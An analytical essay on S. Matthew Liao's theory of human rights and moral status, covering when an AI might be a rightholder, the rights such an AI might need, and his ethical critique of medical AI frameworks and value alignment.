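# S. Matthew Liao on AI ethics, moral status and human rights

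## Liao's theory of human rights

S. Matthew Liao is a moral philosopher at New York University, where he holds a chair in bioethics and directs the Center for Bioethics. His university profile, NYU's *S. Matthew Liao*, lists several works that bear on AI. The earliest is the 2020 volume *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which he edited and to which he contributed the introduction and a chapter on the moral status and rights of AI. The later works are a 2023 paper on AI and health care in *Topoi*, two 2025 pieces on AI and digital governance (with Cheung and Matalon), and a 2026 editorial on frontier AI in health care (with Blumenthal-Barby).

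These writings draw on two theories that Liao first developed for human beings. One is about what gives a being rights, and the other is about what human rights protect.

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, while kicking a car wrongs at most the car's owner. Moral status can come in degrees, and many people think a human being has more of it than a dog. A right is a claim that one party, the rightholder, has on another, the duty-bearer, who must do or refrain from something because of it. If Ann has a right that Ben not assault her, Ben owes a duty to Ann in particular not to do so. This is a negative right, since Ben can satisfy it by leaving her alone. A positive right entitles its holder to some good or service, such as welfare assistance.

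Liao holds that any being with the physical basis for moral agency is a rightholder. This basis is the structure that generates a capacity to act on moral reasons, and in humans it is genetic. His Fundamental Conditions Approach answers the separate question of what human rightholders have rights to.

### From a good life to a right

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1948, includes a right against arbitrary arrest and a right to periodic holidays with pay. Others have since proposed human rights to peace and to assisted suicide, and a right of children to be loved, which Liao has defended in a book. In *Human Rights as Fundamental Conditions for a Good Life*, Liao (2014) wants a way to tell genuine human rights from the rest. He proposes that human beings have human rights to whatever they need, as human beings, to pursue a good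 life.

Liao holds that a good life is one spent pursuing certain "basic activities", which are activities that matter to human life as a whole. Sunbathing is not one, because a life without it is hardly worse. Being a professional philosopher is not one either, because it matters a great deal to Liao's own life but not to human beings as such. Devoting one's life to helping the needy is admirable, but it is not a basic activity. The activities that qualify are deep relationships with family, friends or a partner; knowledge of oneself, other people or how the world works; and pleasures, which can be active (play, creative work) or passive (enjoying something beautiful). A life with none of these could not be good, but a good life needs only some of them and does not require any great accomplishment. Liao says his idea is close to what others call a minimally decent life, except that he spells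 out what is in it. To fill in the list, he would combine anthropological and sociological research with moral argument, adjusting each in light of the other.

The fundamental conditions are what people need in order to pursue these activities, and Liao sorts them into three kinds:

- Goods sustain the body: food, water, air.
- Capacities are powers of the person, among them the capacity to think, to know, to choose freely (liberty), to form relationships and to control the direction of one's life (autonomy).
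- Options are the social forms and institutions that let people use those capacities, such as the option to interact with others or to go on learning.

A passionate sailor may need a yacht for her life to go well, but she has no human right to one, because a yacht is not something that human beings need regardless of what else they need.

From here the derivation takes five steps.

1. If anything is of fundamental importance to human beings, pursuing a good life is.
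2. Anyone who attaches importance to an end must attach that importance to the essential means to it. Someone who cares about making a cake has to care about the flour and the eggs.
3. So having the fundamental conditions is of fundamental importance to human beings.
4. Rights offer powerful protection to those who have them.
5. So it is reasonable to think that human beings have rights to the fundamental conditions.

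Liao assumes without argument that positive rights exist, which libertarians such as Jan Narveson deny. Without that assumption, his argument would yield only a right not to have one's food taken away, rather than a right to food.

The fourth step depends on how rights work. A rightholder can expect what others owe her without asking for it as a favour. More important, on the accounts Liao relies on, a right exempts the interest it protects from the ordinary weighing of gains and losses. Suppose a city could calm thousands of frightened residents by convicting a suspect without a hearing. A utilitarian who simply adds up benefits and harms will find that, with enough residents, their relief outweighs the injury to the suspect. If the suspect has a right to a fair hearing, the residents' relief does not count against it, because nobody has a right to that relief. Liao claims that considerations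 other than rights "typically" cannot override a right. He needs the qualifier because few theorists think human rights are absolute, as Cruft, Liao and Renzo (2015) point out in *The Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights*, and because the law lets states limit rights such as privacy when the interference is proportionate to a legitimate aim. The rule also does not settle conflicts between rights.

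Autonomy illustrates how Liao derives duties from the requirements of a good life. People whose choices are dictated by someone else cannot pursue basic activities such as deep relationships, learning and creative work. Human beings therefore need autonomy as human beings, so it is a fundamental condition and they have a human right to it. Liao thinks it plausible that a marriage one partner cannot leave, as in some forced marriages, violates a human right even if the other partner is loving and respectful. The spouse therefore has a duty not to stop their partner from leaving, and the state presumably has a further duty to make sure that the partner can leave.

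James Griffin's *On Human Rights* (2008), one of the two books that did most to start the current debate, grounds human rights in agency alone, which he understands as choosing a conception of a worthwhile life and being free (and minimally equipped) to pursue it. Griffin feared that if every element of a good life could ground a right, the language of rights would become redundant. Liao replies that Griffin's account has the same problem. Someone may need to learn to sail to be the agent she wants to be, but she has no human right to lessons. Griffin therefore needs a way to identify what is fundamental, just as Liao does, and once he has one, he has less reason to base human rights only on agency.

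Torture is the test case. Griffin says torture violates a human right because it breaks the victim's will. But a torturer who inflicts agony for its own sake, without wanting a confession, still violates a human right. Griffin could answer that agony wrecks a person's agency whatever the torturer wants. That may be true, but it makes the pain itself incidental to what is wrong with torture, which is hard to believe.

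### Nussbaum and the right to a fair trial

Martha Nussbaum's capabilities approach is closer to Liao's theory, since both draw on Aristotle's account of human flourishing. In her terms, a functioning is something a person does or is, and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve it. Someone who hands over money at gunpoint and someone who gives money to a stranger share a functioning, but only the giver has the capability, because only the giver could have done otherwise. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, including life, bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play. She holds that a life worthy of human dignity requires enough of each, and that they form the basis of human rights.

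Liao objects that many human rights leave no room for choice. The Universal Declaration includes rights to recognition as a person before the law, equal protection, a fair hearing and the presumption of innocence, and it prohibits arbitrary arrest. He calls these status rights because they protect people's moral status as persons. If they were rights to capabilities, he argues, people could sometimes choose not to exercise them, but it makes little sense to choose an unfair hearing or to be presumed guilty. He adds that many children's rights, such as those to education and health care, are plainly rights to functionings. Nussbaum agrees about children and says that the functionings help them develop adult capabilities. Liao answers that a child with terminal cancer, who will never be an adult, has those rights too.

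A defender of Nussbaum could reply that Liao conflates having an opportunity with using it. Defendants often decline parts of a fair trial: they plead guilty, waive a jury where the law allows it, or turn down a lawyer. But they cannot give away the standing opportunity to have a fair hearing, and a secure opportunity is what Nussbaum means by a capability. This reply seems right about hearings, but it works less well for the presumption of innocence, which binds the court whatever the defendant wants, and hardly at all for recognition as a person before the law.

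Liao quotes Nussbaum's second answer to those cases, which is to make an exception for dignity. She thinks the state should secure actual respectful treatment, without offering a choice. Liao thinks this concedes too much, because five articles of the Declaration contain status rights. But Nussbaum also bases her list of capabilities on dignity, so the exception and the rule have the same source. Liao's objection succeeds against a theory consisting only of capabilities, but it is doubtful that Nussbaum holds such a theory.

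Liao's own account of status rights can also be challenged. He derives these rights from the idea that people who pursue basic activities will come into conflict and will then need guarantees of fair treatment. Allen Buchanan, whose argument Cruft and colleagues summarise, points out that a person can live a reasonably good life while belonging to a low caste or suffering discrimination. If so, unequal status must be wrong for some reason other than putting a good life out of reach, and equality may need its own foundation.

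### Naturalistic and political conceptions

Griffin, Nussbaum and Liao all assume that people have human rights simply because they are human, a view philosophers call the naturalistic conception. John Rawls, Charles Beitz and Joseph Raz defend a political conception, explaining human rights by their role in modern international politics. For Rawls and Raz, human rights limit a state's internal autonomy, and a state that violates them loses some of its standing to complain when outsiders interfere. Beitz more broadly treats human rights as matters of international concern, which may lead to assistance as well as interference.

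The political camp's best-known objection is that if people have human rights just by being human, then everyone who ever lived had all of them. The Declaration says that elementary education shall be free and compulsory, and Raz asks whether cave dwellers in the Stone Age had a right to that.

In *Political and Naturalistic Conceptions of Human Rights*, Liao and Etinson (2012) called their perspective "largely conciliatory". They reply to Raz by distinguishing the aim of a right from its object, and Liao repeats this reply in his own chapter. The aim of the right to education is that people acquire the knowledge they need to function in their circumstances, and that aim applied to cave dwellers as much as to anyone. The object is the means to the aim, and it changes. For a modern child it is a school, and for a Stone Age child it might have been instruction in hunting and gathering. Liao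 also points out that present-day uncontacted tribes have no elementary schools either, so Raz's reasoning would deny the right to some people alive now, even though Raz says that human rights belong to everyone alive today. A drawback of the distinction, as Cruft and colleagues acknowledge, is that it leaves fairly few timeless rights, certainly fewer than international law contains.

The distinction also raises a problem for Liao's denial that there is a human right to paid holidays. He argues that people need rest but can get it on unpaid holidays, and that anyone too poor to take one has a right to welfare assistance instead. Yet in an economy of wage labour, paid leave looks like a means to rest in much the way that free schooling is a means to knowledge, and welfare payments could cover school fees too. Liao could reply that free schools are the more reliable means, but that would be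 an empirical claim about institutions, which his test for what counts as fundamental does not establish.

The broader case for reconciling the two camps is that they are mostly answering different questions. Naturalistic theorists ask what grounds human rights, while political theorists ask who must uphold them and when others may step in. Someone can therefore hold both that a right rests on our humanity and that, in modern conditions, its duties fall first on states and the international community. In a 2019 chapter on public health, whose abstract appears on NYU's page, Liao also counts every able person in appropriate circumstances among the duty-bearers, along with governments, private foundations and transnational corporations.

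Liao and Etinson also argue that a political conception cannot, by itself, determine which human rights there are. Raz's test starts from an individual interest weighty enough to establish a moral right, and Beitz's model starts from "urgent" interests, but neither provides a list. On their view, political theorists need a naturalistic theory to fill this gap. Political theorists can answer that they too have views about the grounds of human rights, so the political conception is less obviously incomplete than Liao and Etinson suggest.

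### Does importance make a right?

The last step in Liao's derivation is the weakest. If food, liberty and autonomy are fundamentally important to a person, and a right to them would protect her well, then it would be good for her to have that right, but it does not follow that she has it or that anyone else owes her anything. John Tasioulas, who also grounds human rights in interests, includes the missing condition. According to Cruft and colleagues, he holds that an interest grounds a human right only if it is important enough to impose duties on others and those duties are feasible in the circumstances. Liao says only that people need "enough" of the fundamental conditions and that, when a society cannot provide them all, there are likely to be determinate answers about what to do.

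*From a Good Life to Human Rights* (Cruft 2015), Rowan Cruft's published reply to Liao's chapter, begins by noting that respect for human rights does not guarantee well-being, but goes on to defend the prospects of a theory based on well-being. Belic (2016), in a review of *Philosophical Foundations of Human Rights*, describes two of Cruft's worries. First, if human rights are necessary for a good life, then everyone whose rights are violated lacks one, including most people in history. Cruft regards this verdict as a kind of liberal imperialism. Second, if importance alone does not produce a right, something else must explain why it sometimes does, and Cruft suggests dignity.

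Liao can answer part of the first worry. He claims only that people need the fundamental conditions to *pursue* a good life. He accepts that nothing guarantees one, and he holds that a person can live well on a few of the basic activities. But this defence weakens the second step of his derivation. Flour is essential to a cake, whereas a condition that serves just one basic activity may well not be essential to a good life, if such a life needs only some of those activities. Liao allows that the capacity for deep relationships might be such a condition. He replies that people should have an adequate range of conditions, in case they change their minds about how to live. His argument then depends on a further, more contestable value, that of having several kinds of good life open. This may explain another of Cruft's charges, reported in *Minimalism, Determinacy, and Human Rights* (2021), that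 Liao's version of the link between rights and a good life implies a controversial pluralism about value.

*Human Rights and the Minimally Good Life* defends a related but more cautious theory. It holds that human rights protect at least people's ability to live minimally good lives, but concedes that this may not explain every human right. A person whose vote is taken away may still have a minimally good life. The paper also considers the objection that even a slave might have the welfare and autonomy that such a life requires. It responds that human rights may have other grounds as well, such as equality or dignity.

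Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel instead hold that people have human rights because of their basic moral status, and that the rights express the worth of the person, whether or not they also serve her interests. This view explains why others owe her something, which Liao's derivation does not explain well, but it is much less good at explaining what they owe. Cruft and colleagues note that Thomas Hobbes's "right of nature", which permits each person to do anything she judges necessary to survive, also confers a kind of high status, yet it is clearly very different from the rights in the Universal Declaration. The two approaches fit together well, because moral status would explain why there are duties at all and the fundamental conditions would determine what those duties are.

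Liao could make this repair with a claim from his other work. According to the abstract that NYU reproduces, his argument in a 2019 paper on genetic engineering relies on two separate claims, that human beings have equal moral status and that they have human rights to the fundamental conditions for pursuing a good life. In 2014 he tried to derive the second claim from importance alone, without using the first. Adding the first claim as a premise would make the derivation more secure, but the theory of human rights would then depend on his account of what gives a being moral status.

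## When an AI would have moral status and rights

Liao's account of moral status starts from a dilemma. Most people believe that all humans have rights, including newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities. If rights depend on a sophisticated ability, such as reasoning about right and wrong, then some humans have no rights. A philosopher can include everyone by saying that being human is enough, but this invites the charge of what Peter Singer calls speciesism, favouring one species over others without sufficient justification. In *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, Liao (2010) bases rights on the genetic basis for moral agency, a property that virtually all humans have and that members of other species could have too.

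### The genetic account and its critics

Liao also requires that these genes be "integrated" in the organism, meaning that they are activated and coordinate with one another in an appropriate way. This is presumably why a skin cell, which contains a whole human genome, is not a rightholder.

On Liao's account, a newborn is a rightholder because she has the genes for moral agency, though she is not yet a moral agent. An infant with anencephaly, born without most of the brain, doesn't even have the potential to become a moral agent, but she too is a rightholder if she has the genes. Liao points out that the known causes of anencephaly are mostly environmental, such as a lack of folic acid. His account differs from one based on potential, since the infant has the genes now, whatever her prospects. It also differs from one based on what is normal for a species, since each individual must have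 the genes herself.

Liao says "virtually all" humans because a genetic disorder might remove the genetic basis for moral agency. He thinks actual disorders rarely, if ever, do so. In many single-gene disorders, certain amino acids build up and poison a brain that was developing normally, and an early change of diet can prevent the harm. Liao infers that the genes for moral agency were intact and that something else kept moral agency from developing.

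Christopher Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, argues that this distinction cannot matter so much. He imagines a child, Betsy, who is conscious but will never be a moral agent because radiation has damaged her genes. Her doctors say that the damage spared the genes for moral agency, which would make her a rightholder on Liao's account. Months later the doctors discover that they swapped her results with another child's and that Betsy is missing one of those genes. The two children are equally sentient, equally intelligent and equally incapable of moral agency. Grau asks how their status as rightholders could depend on which of them is missing the gene.

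Liao (2012) replies in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status* that a gene for moral agency may be so important to the brain that a being without it would not be human. More important, the genetic basis for moral agency is sufficient for having rights but not necessary, so Betsy may have rights on other grounds. Liao adds that one can construct the same story against any theory. Grau himself thinks that belonging to the human species is enough for full moral status, but a doctor could discover that a child lacks a gene needed for being human. If sentience is what matters, a doctor could discover that a child who seemed sentient is not.

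The parallel works against Grau's speciesism but is less convincing for sentience. Learning that a child feels nothing tells us something about her life, including whether it can go well or badly for her, whereas Betsy's missing gene makes no difference to what she can do or feel. Liao therefore needs some other ground for her rights, which he does not specify. It can't simply be sentience, because in 2010 he used the turtle as an example of a sentient animal that is not a rightholder. If a car is about to hit a turtle and a person, and we can save only one, he thinks we ought to save the person.

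The account also appears to make embryos rightholders. When Liao spoke about the moral status of AI at Bowling Green State University, someone in the audience asked whether his view gave moral status to a fetus. As David Dupont reported in *Scholar ponders a future when artificial intelligence will have rights*, Liao answered that the right to bodily integrity would take precedence, just as nobody has to give up a limb to save another person. He accepted that some reasons for an abortion may be specious, but said that having a fundamental right means sometimes being free to misuse it. This is a reasonable defence of abortion for someone who thinks the fetus has rights, but it does not apply to embryos in a laboratory freezer, which are not using anyone's body. Anyone who is confident that a fertility clinic may discard its spare embryos therefore has a reason to reject the account.

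### From genes to code

In 2010 Liao already allowed that a "super" artificial intelligence could be a rightholder if it had something functionally similar to the genetic basis for moral agency, so his account does not depend on genes as such. He called the more general property the physical basis for moral agency. His 2020 chapter "The Moral Status and Rights of Artificial Intelligence" applies the idea to AI. The first two premises of the argument below come from the abstract on NYU's page, and the third comes from Liao's 2012 paper.

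1. If an AI is alive, conscious or sentient, can feel pain, has desires, or has rational or moral agency, it should have the same kind of moral status as other entities with the same kind of intrinsic property.
2. Having the physical basis for moral agency is sufficient for human-level moral status and for being a rightholder.
3. An AI could have the physical basis for moral agency.
4. So an AI could have human-level moral status and be a rightholder.

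The first premise allows AIs to have very different levels of moral status. In the Bowling Green talk, Liao described moral status as rising from rocks to plants, to animals, and then to animals with moral agency. On this view, an AI that could feel pain but had no basis for moral agency would matter roughly as much as an animal that feels pain.

"Alive" is the unusual item on the list. Germán Massaguer Gómez, in a 2021 review, *Reseña de Liao, M. (ed.), 2020, Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, calls Liao's use of the word an enormous conceptual step because it allows for life beyond biology. Liao had argued for something similar in *Twinning, Inorganic Replacement, and the Organism View* (2010). There he considers the theory that each of us is essentially an organism, and argues against Eric Olson that this theory allows us to survive the replacement of our organic parts by inorganic ones.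 If he is right, an organism need not be made of carbon compounds. This has little moral importance, though, because an AI that was merely alive would have the moral status of a plant.

The second premise gives only a sufficient condition for having rights, so it cannot establish that an AI has none. An AI without the physical basis might have high moral status for another reason. In *Full Rights Dilemma*, Schwitzgebel (2023) makes the same point about persons in general: depending on what grounds moral status, a being could have a high degree of it without the usual abilities of an agent.

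Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue for AI rights without relying on any theory of what grounds those rights. They first made the argument in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, then restated it in Liao's volume as the No-Relevant-Difference Argument, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (Schwitzgebel and Garza 2020). They argue that if one entity deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them. Some possible AIs have no relevant differences from human beings, so those AIs deserve a similar degree of moral consideration to ours. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both accept this while disagreeing about which differences are relevant, much as people can oppose racism without agreeing on why human beings matter.

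Liao's first premise is broadly similar, but his second commits him to a particular property, which makes his theory more informative and easier to attack. Schwitzgebel and Garza's argument doesn't identify which AIs have rights, and they expect both moral theory and the psychology of AI to stay uncertain for a long time. They therefore recommend not creating AIs whose moral status is unclear. Otherwise we might one day leave five people to die in a fire to save six robots that turn out to be unconscious, or treat as property beings that matter as much as we do. Liao's theory removes some of the uncertainty about what to look for, but it doesn't make that property easier to detect, and someone who is unsure whether the theory is true still faces the same choice.

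Two of Grau's objections apply directly to AI. In the first, he imagines a lawnmower whose hardware and software are functionally similar to the genetic basis for moral agency but are permanently disabled by damage. The lawnmower will never feel anything or act on a moral reason. Yet on Liao's account it seems to be a rightholder, with a stronger claim than a turtle or a whale.

Liao answers that a machine with the physical basis for moral agency would no longer be a mere lawnmower, just as a cabbage with the relevant human genes integrated into it would no longer be a cabbage. He also says the damage confuses matters because it brings in people's doubts about anencephalic infants. Grau himself thinks those infants are rightholders, so Liao finds it disingenuous of Grau to use such a case. This seems unfair to Grau, who bases the infants' status on their being human, which the lawnmower is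 not. Liao's theory, by contrast, treats the infant and the broken machine alike, so he has to accept the result for both.

Grau's other objection is that a stretch of code matters only because of what it normally produces. If moral agency is the valuable thing, the code has merely instrumental value. Liao replies that something with only instrumental value, such as water, can still be very important morally. But water is important because people need it, and nobody owes anything to the water. The comparison shows that the physical basis could be important without showing that it could make its possessor a rightholder. Liao also says that something can be valuable both for its effects and for its own sake, as a game of tennis can. That is true, but it gives us no reason to think that the code is valuable in both ways.

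Liao does not claim to have an independent argument for his account, and he suspects that no account of rightholding has a non-circular defence. The main support for his account is its fit with the conviction that virtually all human beings have rights. I think this support is much weaker for AIs. Liao's account and its rivals differ over infants and people with severe disabilities. Most of us have firm convictions about those cases, which we can use to test the accounts, but we have no comparable convictions about a dormant or damaged machine.

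### Three routes to an artificial rightholder

In the Bowling Green talk, Liao described three ways an AI might acquire the physical basis for moral agency. One is to scan a human brain and run a simulation of it as software. He argued that the simulation would have moral agency because the brain does. He mentioned a billion-dollar European project to model the brain and said that this route "may be possible". In his 2012 paper, he had argued that people who uploaded themselves to a supercomputer could keep their moral status, provided that their new selves had something functionally similar to the genetic basis for moral agency.

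An AI with the physical basis for moral agency could also come about gradually. The US government has funded research on replacing neurons to repair the injured brains of veterans. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons with artificial ones, one at a time, nothing would seem to change at any step, and the result would be such an AI. The argument is attractive because it is hard to say which neuron's replacement would end the person's rights. But many changes too small to notice can add up to a large one. The patient's experience could also fade while her behaviour stayed the same, so a sceptic who thinks rights require consciousness will want more evidence than her behaviour.

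Liao doubted the last route, programming. An AI coded to play chess cannot also make coffee. Programmers could try to write more general rules for moral questions, but he thought they would be too specific. He also thought that "you would still be telling the computer what to do", and an entity that only follows rules has no moral agency.

Systems that learn avoid part of this doubt. Developers train a large language model on a vast body of text and then adjust it using feedback, rather than writing out rules for answering moral questions. The same model can discuss chess, coffee and euthanasia, so its abilities are not specific in the way Liao had in mind. Its developers still shape what it does, but parents and teachers also shape children, so Liao cannot count such influence against moral agency without denying it to everyone.

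The remaining doubt is whether a trained system acts on moral reasons or merely reproduces the answers its trainers approved. Peter Railton, in another chapter of Liao's volume, recommends that machines learn morality as children do, by attending to how others act and respond. Symons (2025), in *Review Essay*, observes that the training of language models arguably does this already. He adds that machine learning tends to produce systems that stay close to the consensus, whereas mature moral sensitivity usually requires the capacity to criticise it. That capacity is a better test than whether a system has rules, because a system that could find and explain a fault in the norms it had learned would be hard to dismiss as a rule-follower.

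"Physical basis" is also ambiguous when a system learns. In human beings the basis is the genes, which build the brain, whereas an uploaded brain is a copy of what the genes built. This difference does not matter for the upload, which would already be a moral agent, but it matters for a neural network. Suppose that some network would become a moral agent by the end of its training. At the start, its architecture and learning procedure look rather like an embryo's genes, in that they are active, work together, and will generate moral agency in the right environment. Liao would then seem committed to saying that the network has rights from the first day of training. His reply about bodily integrity would not help a developer who wanted to stop training, because the network is not inside anyone's body.

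Liao could answer that an untrained network is too generic to have the basis for moral agency, since different data would have turned it into a weather-forecasting system. That is plausible, but it means that much of the basis comes from training. The basis might then be complete only when the network was close to being a moral agent, which would make his account hard to distinguish, for AIs, from the actual-agency view he rejects for human beings.

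### Consciousness and interests

Many philosophers would object that a machine could meet all of Liao's requirements and still have no inner life. People's ordinary moral judgements also seem to link moral status to inner life. Akechi and colleagues (2018), as summarised in Sentience Institute's *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities Appendix*, compared how 33 autistic and 45 non-autistic people ascribed agency and experience to different entities. Both groups ascribed more agency to robots than to dogs or human infants, but about as little experience to robots as to rocks. Moral consideration was associated with experience, and moral blame with agency. Schwitzgebel and Garza assume that human-like rights require consciousness, or at least the potential for it. They argue that both main ethical traditions implicitly share this assumption, because utilitarians care about pleasure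 and suffering, which are conscious states, and the reasoning that matters to Kantians is normally conscious.

Liao could accept this if moral agency requires consciousness, because anything that produced moral agency would then also produce consciousness. But whether it does is disputed. *Artificial Persons* (2026) cites Semler, who argues that the core capacities for moral agency can exist without consciousness, and Sinnott-Armstrong and Conitzer, who argue that at least some moral rights do not depend on consciousness. It also contends that there is a stronger initial case for AI systems having the higher capacities associated with human dignity than there has been for any other nonhuman candidate, and that focusing on sentience alone would overlook this case. Liao's view belongs on this side of the debate, which is the more controversial one. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) acknowledges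 that its own case for moral consideration based on agency is more controversial than its case based on consciousness.

Basl and Bowen (2020) argue in *AI as a Moral Right-Holder* that current AI systems have no rights because they have no well-being. They rely on the interest theory, which they regard as one of the most plausible theories of rights, and which holds that only a being with interests or well-being can have rights. They are less sure about future systems, because it will be hard to tell whether these have interests. Their claim about current systems is open to challenge, because Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), whom *Artificial Persons* discusses, argue that leading theories of well-being and of mental states together predict that certain AI systems may have well-being without being conscious.

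The interest theory is a problem for Liao because his own theory of human rights derives their content from what people need for a good life. If nothing could be good or bad for an AI, the same method would give it no specific rights, even if it had the physical basis for moral agency and so counted as a rightholder. Liao could avoid this result by arguing that things can be good or bad for any being with that basis. That is believable for an uploaded person, but he would need to show why it is also true of a damaged machine that will never have a goal or a feeling.

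### Which rights, and could an AI outrank a human?

At Bowling Green, Liao approached the rights of AIs by asking what they would need to flourish. He suggested control over their subjective rate of time. A digital mind on faster hardware might think for what felt like ten hours during one hour on the clock. Whoever controlled its speed could make it wait what felt like years for a reply, or slow it down until the world changed beyond recognition between two of its thoughts. An AI that could not control its own speed would have little control over the course of its life. Humans have no such right because nobody can change the speed of a human brain in this way.

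*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) supports the same general approach. It examines a view on which an AI's rights are grounded in its nature rather than in what would be expedient to grant. Many human rights come from wants and needs that depend on our biology, so settling an AI's rights would require knowing what kind of being it is, not only whether it is conscious or an agent. An uploaded human might still need friendship and knowledge, but an AI with a different origin might not, and Liao has not worked out a list of basic activities for such an AI.

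Liao thought that AIs would probably not have a right to procreate, because they could easily make millions of copies of themselves. This is a good reason to restrict copying, but unlike the reason about time, it concerns the effect on everyone else. Whether the right exists should depend on whether the AI needs to reproduce to live well. If it does, Liao's method suggests that the AI has the right, and that the rights of others limit how the AI may use it.

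Liao also thinks that an AI could have a higher moral status than a human being. According to Dupont's report, greater intelligence, rationality or empathy would not be enough; the AI would need some quality that nobody has yet identified. This fits his view that a brilliant person does not have more moral status than a slow one, since both have the physical basis for moral agency. It would be arbitrary to give the same difference in intelligence more weight because one of the two is a machine. Liao places humans above turtles because humans have a further property that turtles lack. A being above us would likewise need a property that goes beyond moral agency, roughly as moral agency goes beyond sentience.

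Schwitzgebel and Garza consider a simpler possibility. If moral consideration depends on the capacity for pleasure and suffering, an AI that could feel far more of both might deserve more consideration than we do. They don't rule this out, but note that emotionally volatile people do not seem to deserve more consideration than calm ones. Liao's requirement of a new quality avoids this difficulty, but no one can say what that quality would be or how a human being could recognise it.

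It is also unclear what the higher status would entitle an AI to. Liao's reason for saving a person before a turtle is that only the person is a rightholder. A person and a superior AI would both be rightholders, so that reason would not favour saving either one over the other. To conclude that one should save the AI, Liao would need a further principle that ranks rightholders by status, and under that principle human beings would have to accept a lower place.

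## AI in medicine and public health

Medical algorithms can violate patients' rights, even though most are nowhere near having rights of their own. Liao takes up this problem in a 2023 paper in *Topoi*. By then, companies, governments and universities had published more than 80 ethical frameworks for AI. Many borrow the four principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy (patients understand and consent to what happens to them), beneficence (promoting well-being), non-maleficence (avoiding undue harm) and justice (sharing benefits and burdens fairly). Others add transparency or trust, and some include principles of their own, such as Microsoft's "inclusiveness". In the abstract, which NYU reproduces, Liao objects that these frameworks do not explain what justifies their recommendations or how to use them in practice. A developer who finds inclusiveness on one list but not another has no way to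 tell which list is right.

Liao proposes using his theory of human rights to test whether a recommendation is a genuine ethical principle. A recommendation passes if it protects something human beings need to pursue a good life.

### Which principles pass

Autonomy passes because people need control over the direction of their lives. A patient who does not understand a device, or who uses it under pressure, lacks some of that control. Liao concludes that patients have a right to enough information and time to decide about an AI application, and to decide without coercion or exploitation. Non-maleficence passes because injuries make it harder to pursue the basic activities. Patients therefore have a right not to be harmed unnecessarily, and companies and researchers should do whatever they can to minimise the risk.

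This gives the two principles the justification that Liao found missing, but it does less to provide the more concrete guidance he also wanted. Much depends on how "unnecessarily" is interpreted, and the theory does not determine how many false alarms are acceptable for each tumour that doctors catch early.

Liao does not apply the test to justice, which is a harder case. He describes an algorithm that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated patients' needs from what their care had cost. Black patients often spend less on health care than white patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than white patients who were equally sick. Under Liao's theory, this is wrong if the Black patients needed the extra care for an adequate level of health. If they already had enough, nobody lost a fundamental condition, yet the unequal treatment still looks wrong. Liao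 would then have to appeal to status rights such as equal protection, and Buchanan's objection to his account of those rights would apply too.

Consent can also conflict with justice. The Royal Free, a British hospital trust, gave Google DeepMind the data of about 1.6 million patients to test a way of detecting kidney injuries, without properly informing them. Evans (2023), in *Rules for Robots, and Why Medical AI Breaks Them*, warns that rules based on individual consent, the obvious remedy, can bias the data medical AI learns from and so make care less equitable. If members of one group refuse more often, for example, an algorithm will learn less about them. Liao's theory includes rights on both sides of this conflict but does not rank them.

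### Value alignment and respect for persons

"Value alignment", a popular recommendation for AI, fails Liao's test. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, recommends designing highly autonomous AI systems so that their goals and behaviour match human values. Liao takes advocates of value alignment to mean that an AI should learn those values by observing how people behave. He objects that human values vary widely and only some are good. Many people regard Mother Teresa as a moral exemplar, but others admire racists, and nobody should build an AI that shares the second group's values.

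Liao would rather have designers build AI systems that respect persons as ends in themselves. This principle passes his test because if others were free to use us as mere means to their ends, we would not control the direction of our lives.

Liao's objection works against an AI that copies whatever people do, but alignment does not have to mean copying. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, a forum post, separates the technical problem of alignment from the ethical problem of deciding which values an AI should have. Liao's objection concerns only the ethical problem. Anyone who wants an AI to respect persons must still solve the technical one, so his principle is better understood as a proposal about which values to align AI with. An AI can also observe behaviour without imitating it, for example by studying a racist to predict what he will do.

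Respect is also not much easier to specify than values are. It clearly rules out some things, such as experimenting on patients without their consent, but it often leaves several options open. In *Computational ethics*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) discuss donated kidneys, which are always scarce. Different ways of matching donors to patients can save the same number of people but leave out different patients. Several of these matchings may treat every patient as an end, so an algorithm needs a further basis for choosing among them.

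The paper, which Liao wrote with 19 others, gives human judgment a much larger role than his criticism of alignment would suggest. In philosophy, "reflective equilibrium" is the state in which a person's general principles agree with her judgments about particular cases, after she has revised each in light of the other. In the computational version, researchers write the principles as code or mathematics and measure the judgments in representative samples of experts and the public. When principles and judgments conflict, the researchers revise one or the other.

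For kidney allocation, researchers first ask people which features of a patient matter morally, such as urgency, and which do not, such as race. They then have people choose between pairs of hypothetical patients and train an AI on the choices to learn how much weight each relevant feature should get. Finally, they adjust the system using evidence about what unbiased people would choose.

This procedure can filter out a racist's preferences, but someone has to decide what counts as a bias, and a survey cannot settle that if the bias is common. Awad and colleagues describe a German commission on self-driving cars that prohibited using victims' ages to decide whom to save. In surveys, the public typically chose to spare the young over the old. The paper leaves open which view should prevail, and respect for persons does not obviously settle it, because both sides can claim to respect everyone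 involved.

Liao can accept both papers if rights limit the options and the public chooses among those that remain. In a 2025 essay, he and five co-authors distinguish four reasons for asking the public about moral questions: to spot issues, to frame messages that people will follow, to get substantive moral guidance and to make a procedure fair. His point about racists counts against treating public opinion as moral guidance, but not against letting the public help choose between several permissible ways of allocating kidneys.

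### Basic health and who must protect it

Liao's argument about medical algorithms relies on two further rights. Liao (2016), in *Health (care) and human rights*, defines basic health as the adequate functioning of the parts of our organism that we need in order to develop and exercise the fundamental capacities, such as thinking. A benign cyst that affects only someone's singing is a matter of non-basic health. The World Health Organization defines health more broadly, as complete physical, mental and social well-being, so a person could lack health merely because she did not have her dream job. Norman Daniels defines health as normal functioning for the species. Liao objects that Daniels's definition would make homosexuality a pathology because it interferes with statistically normal reproduction, even though it does not affect the fundamental capacities.

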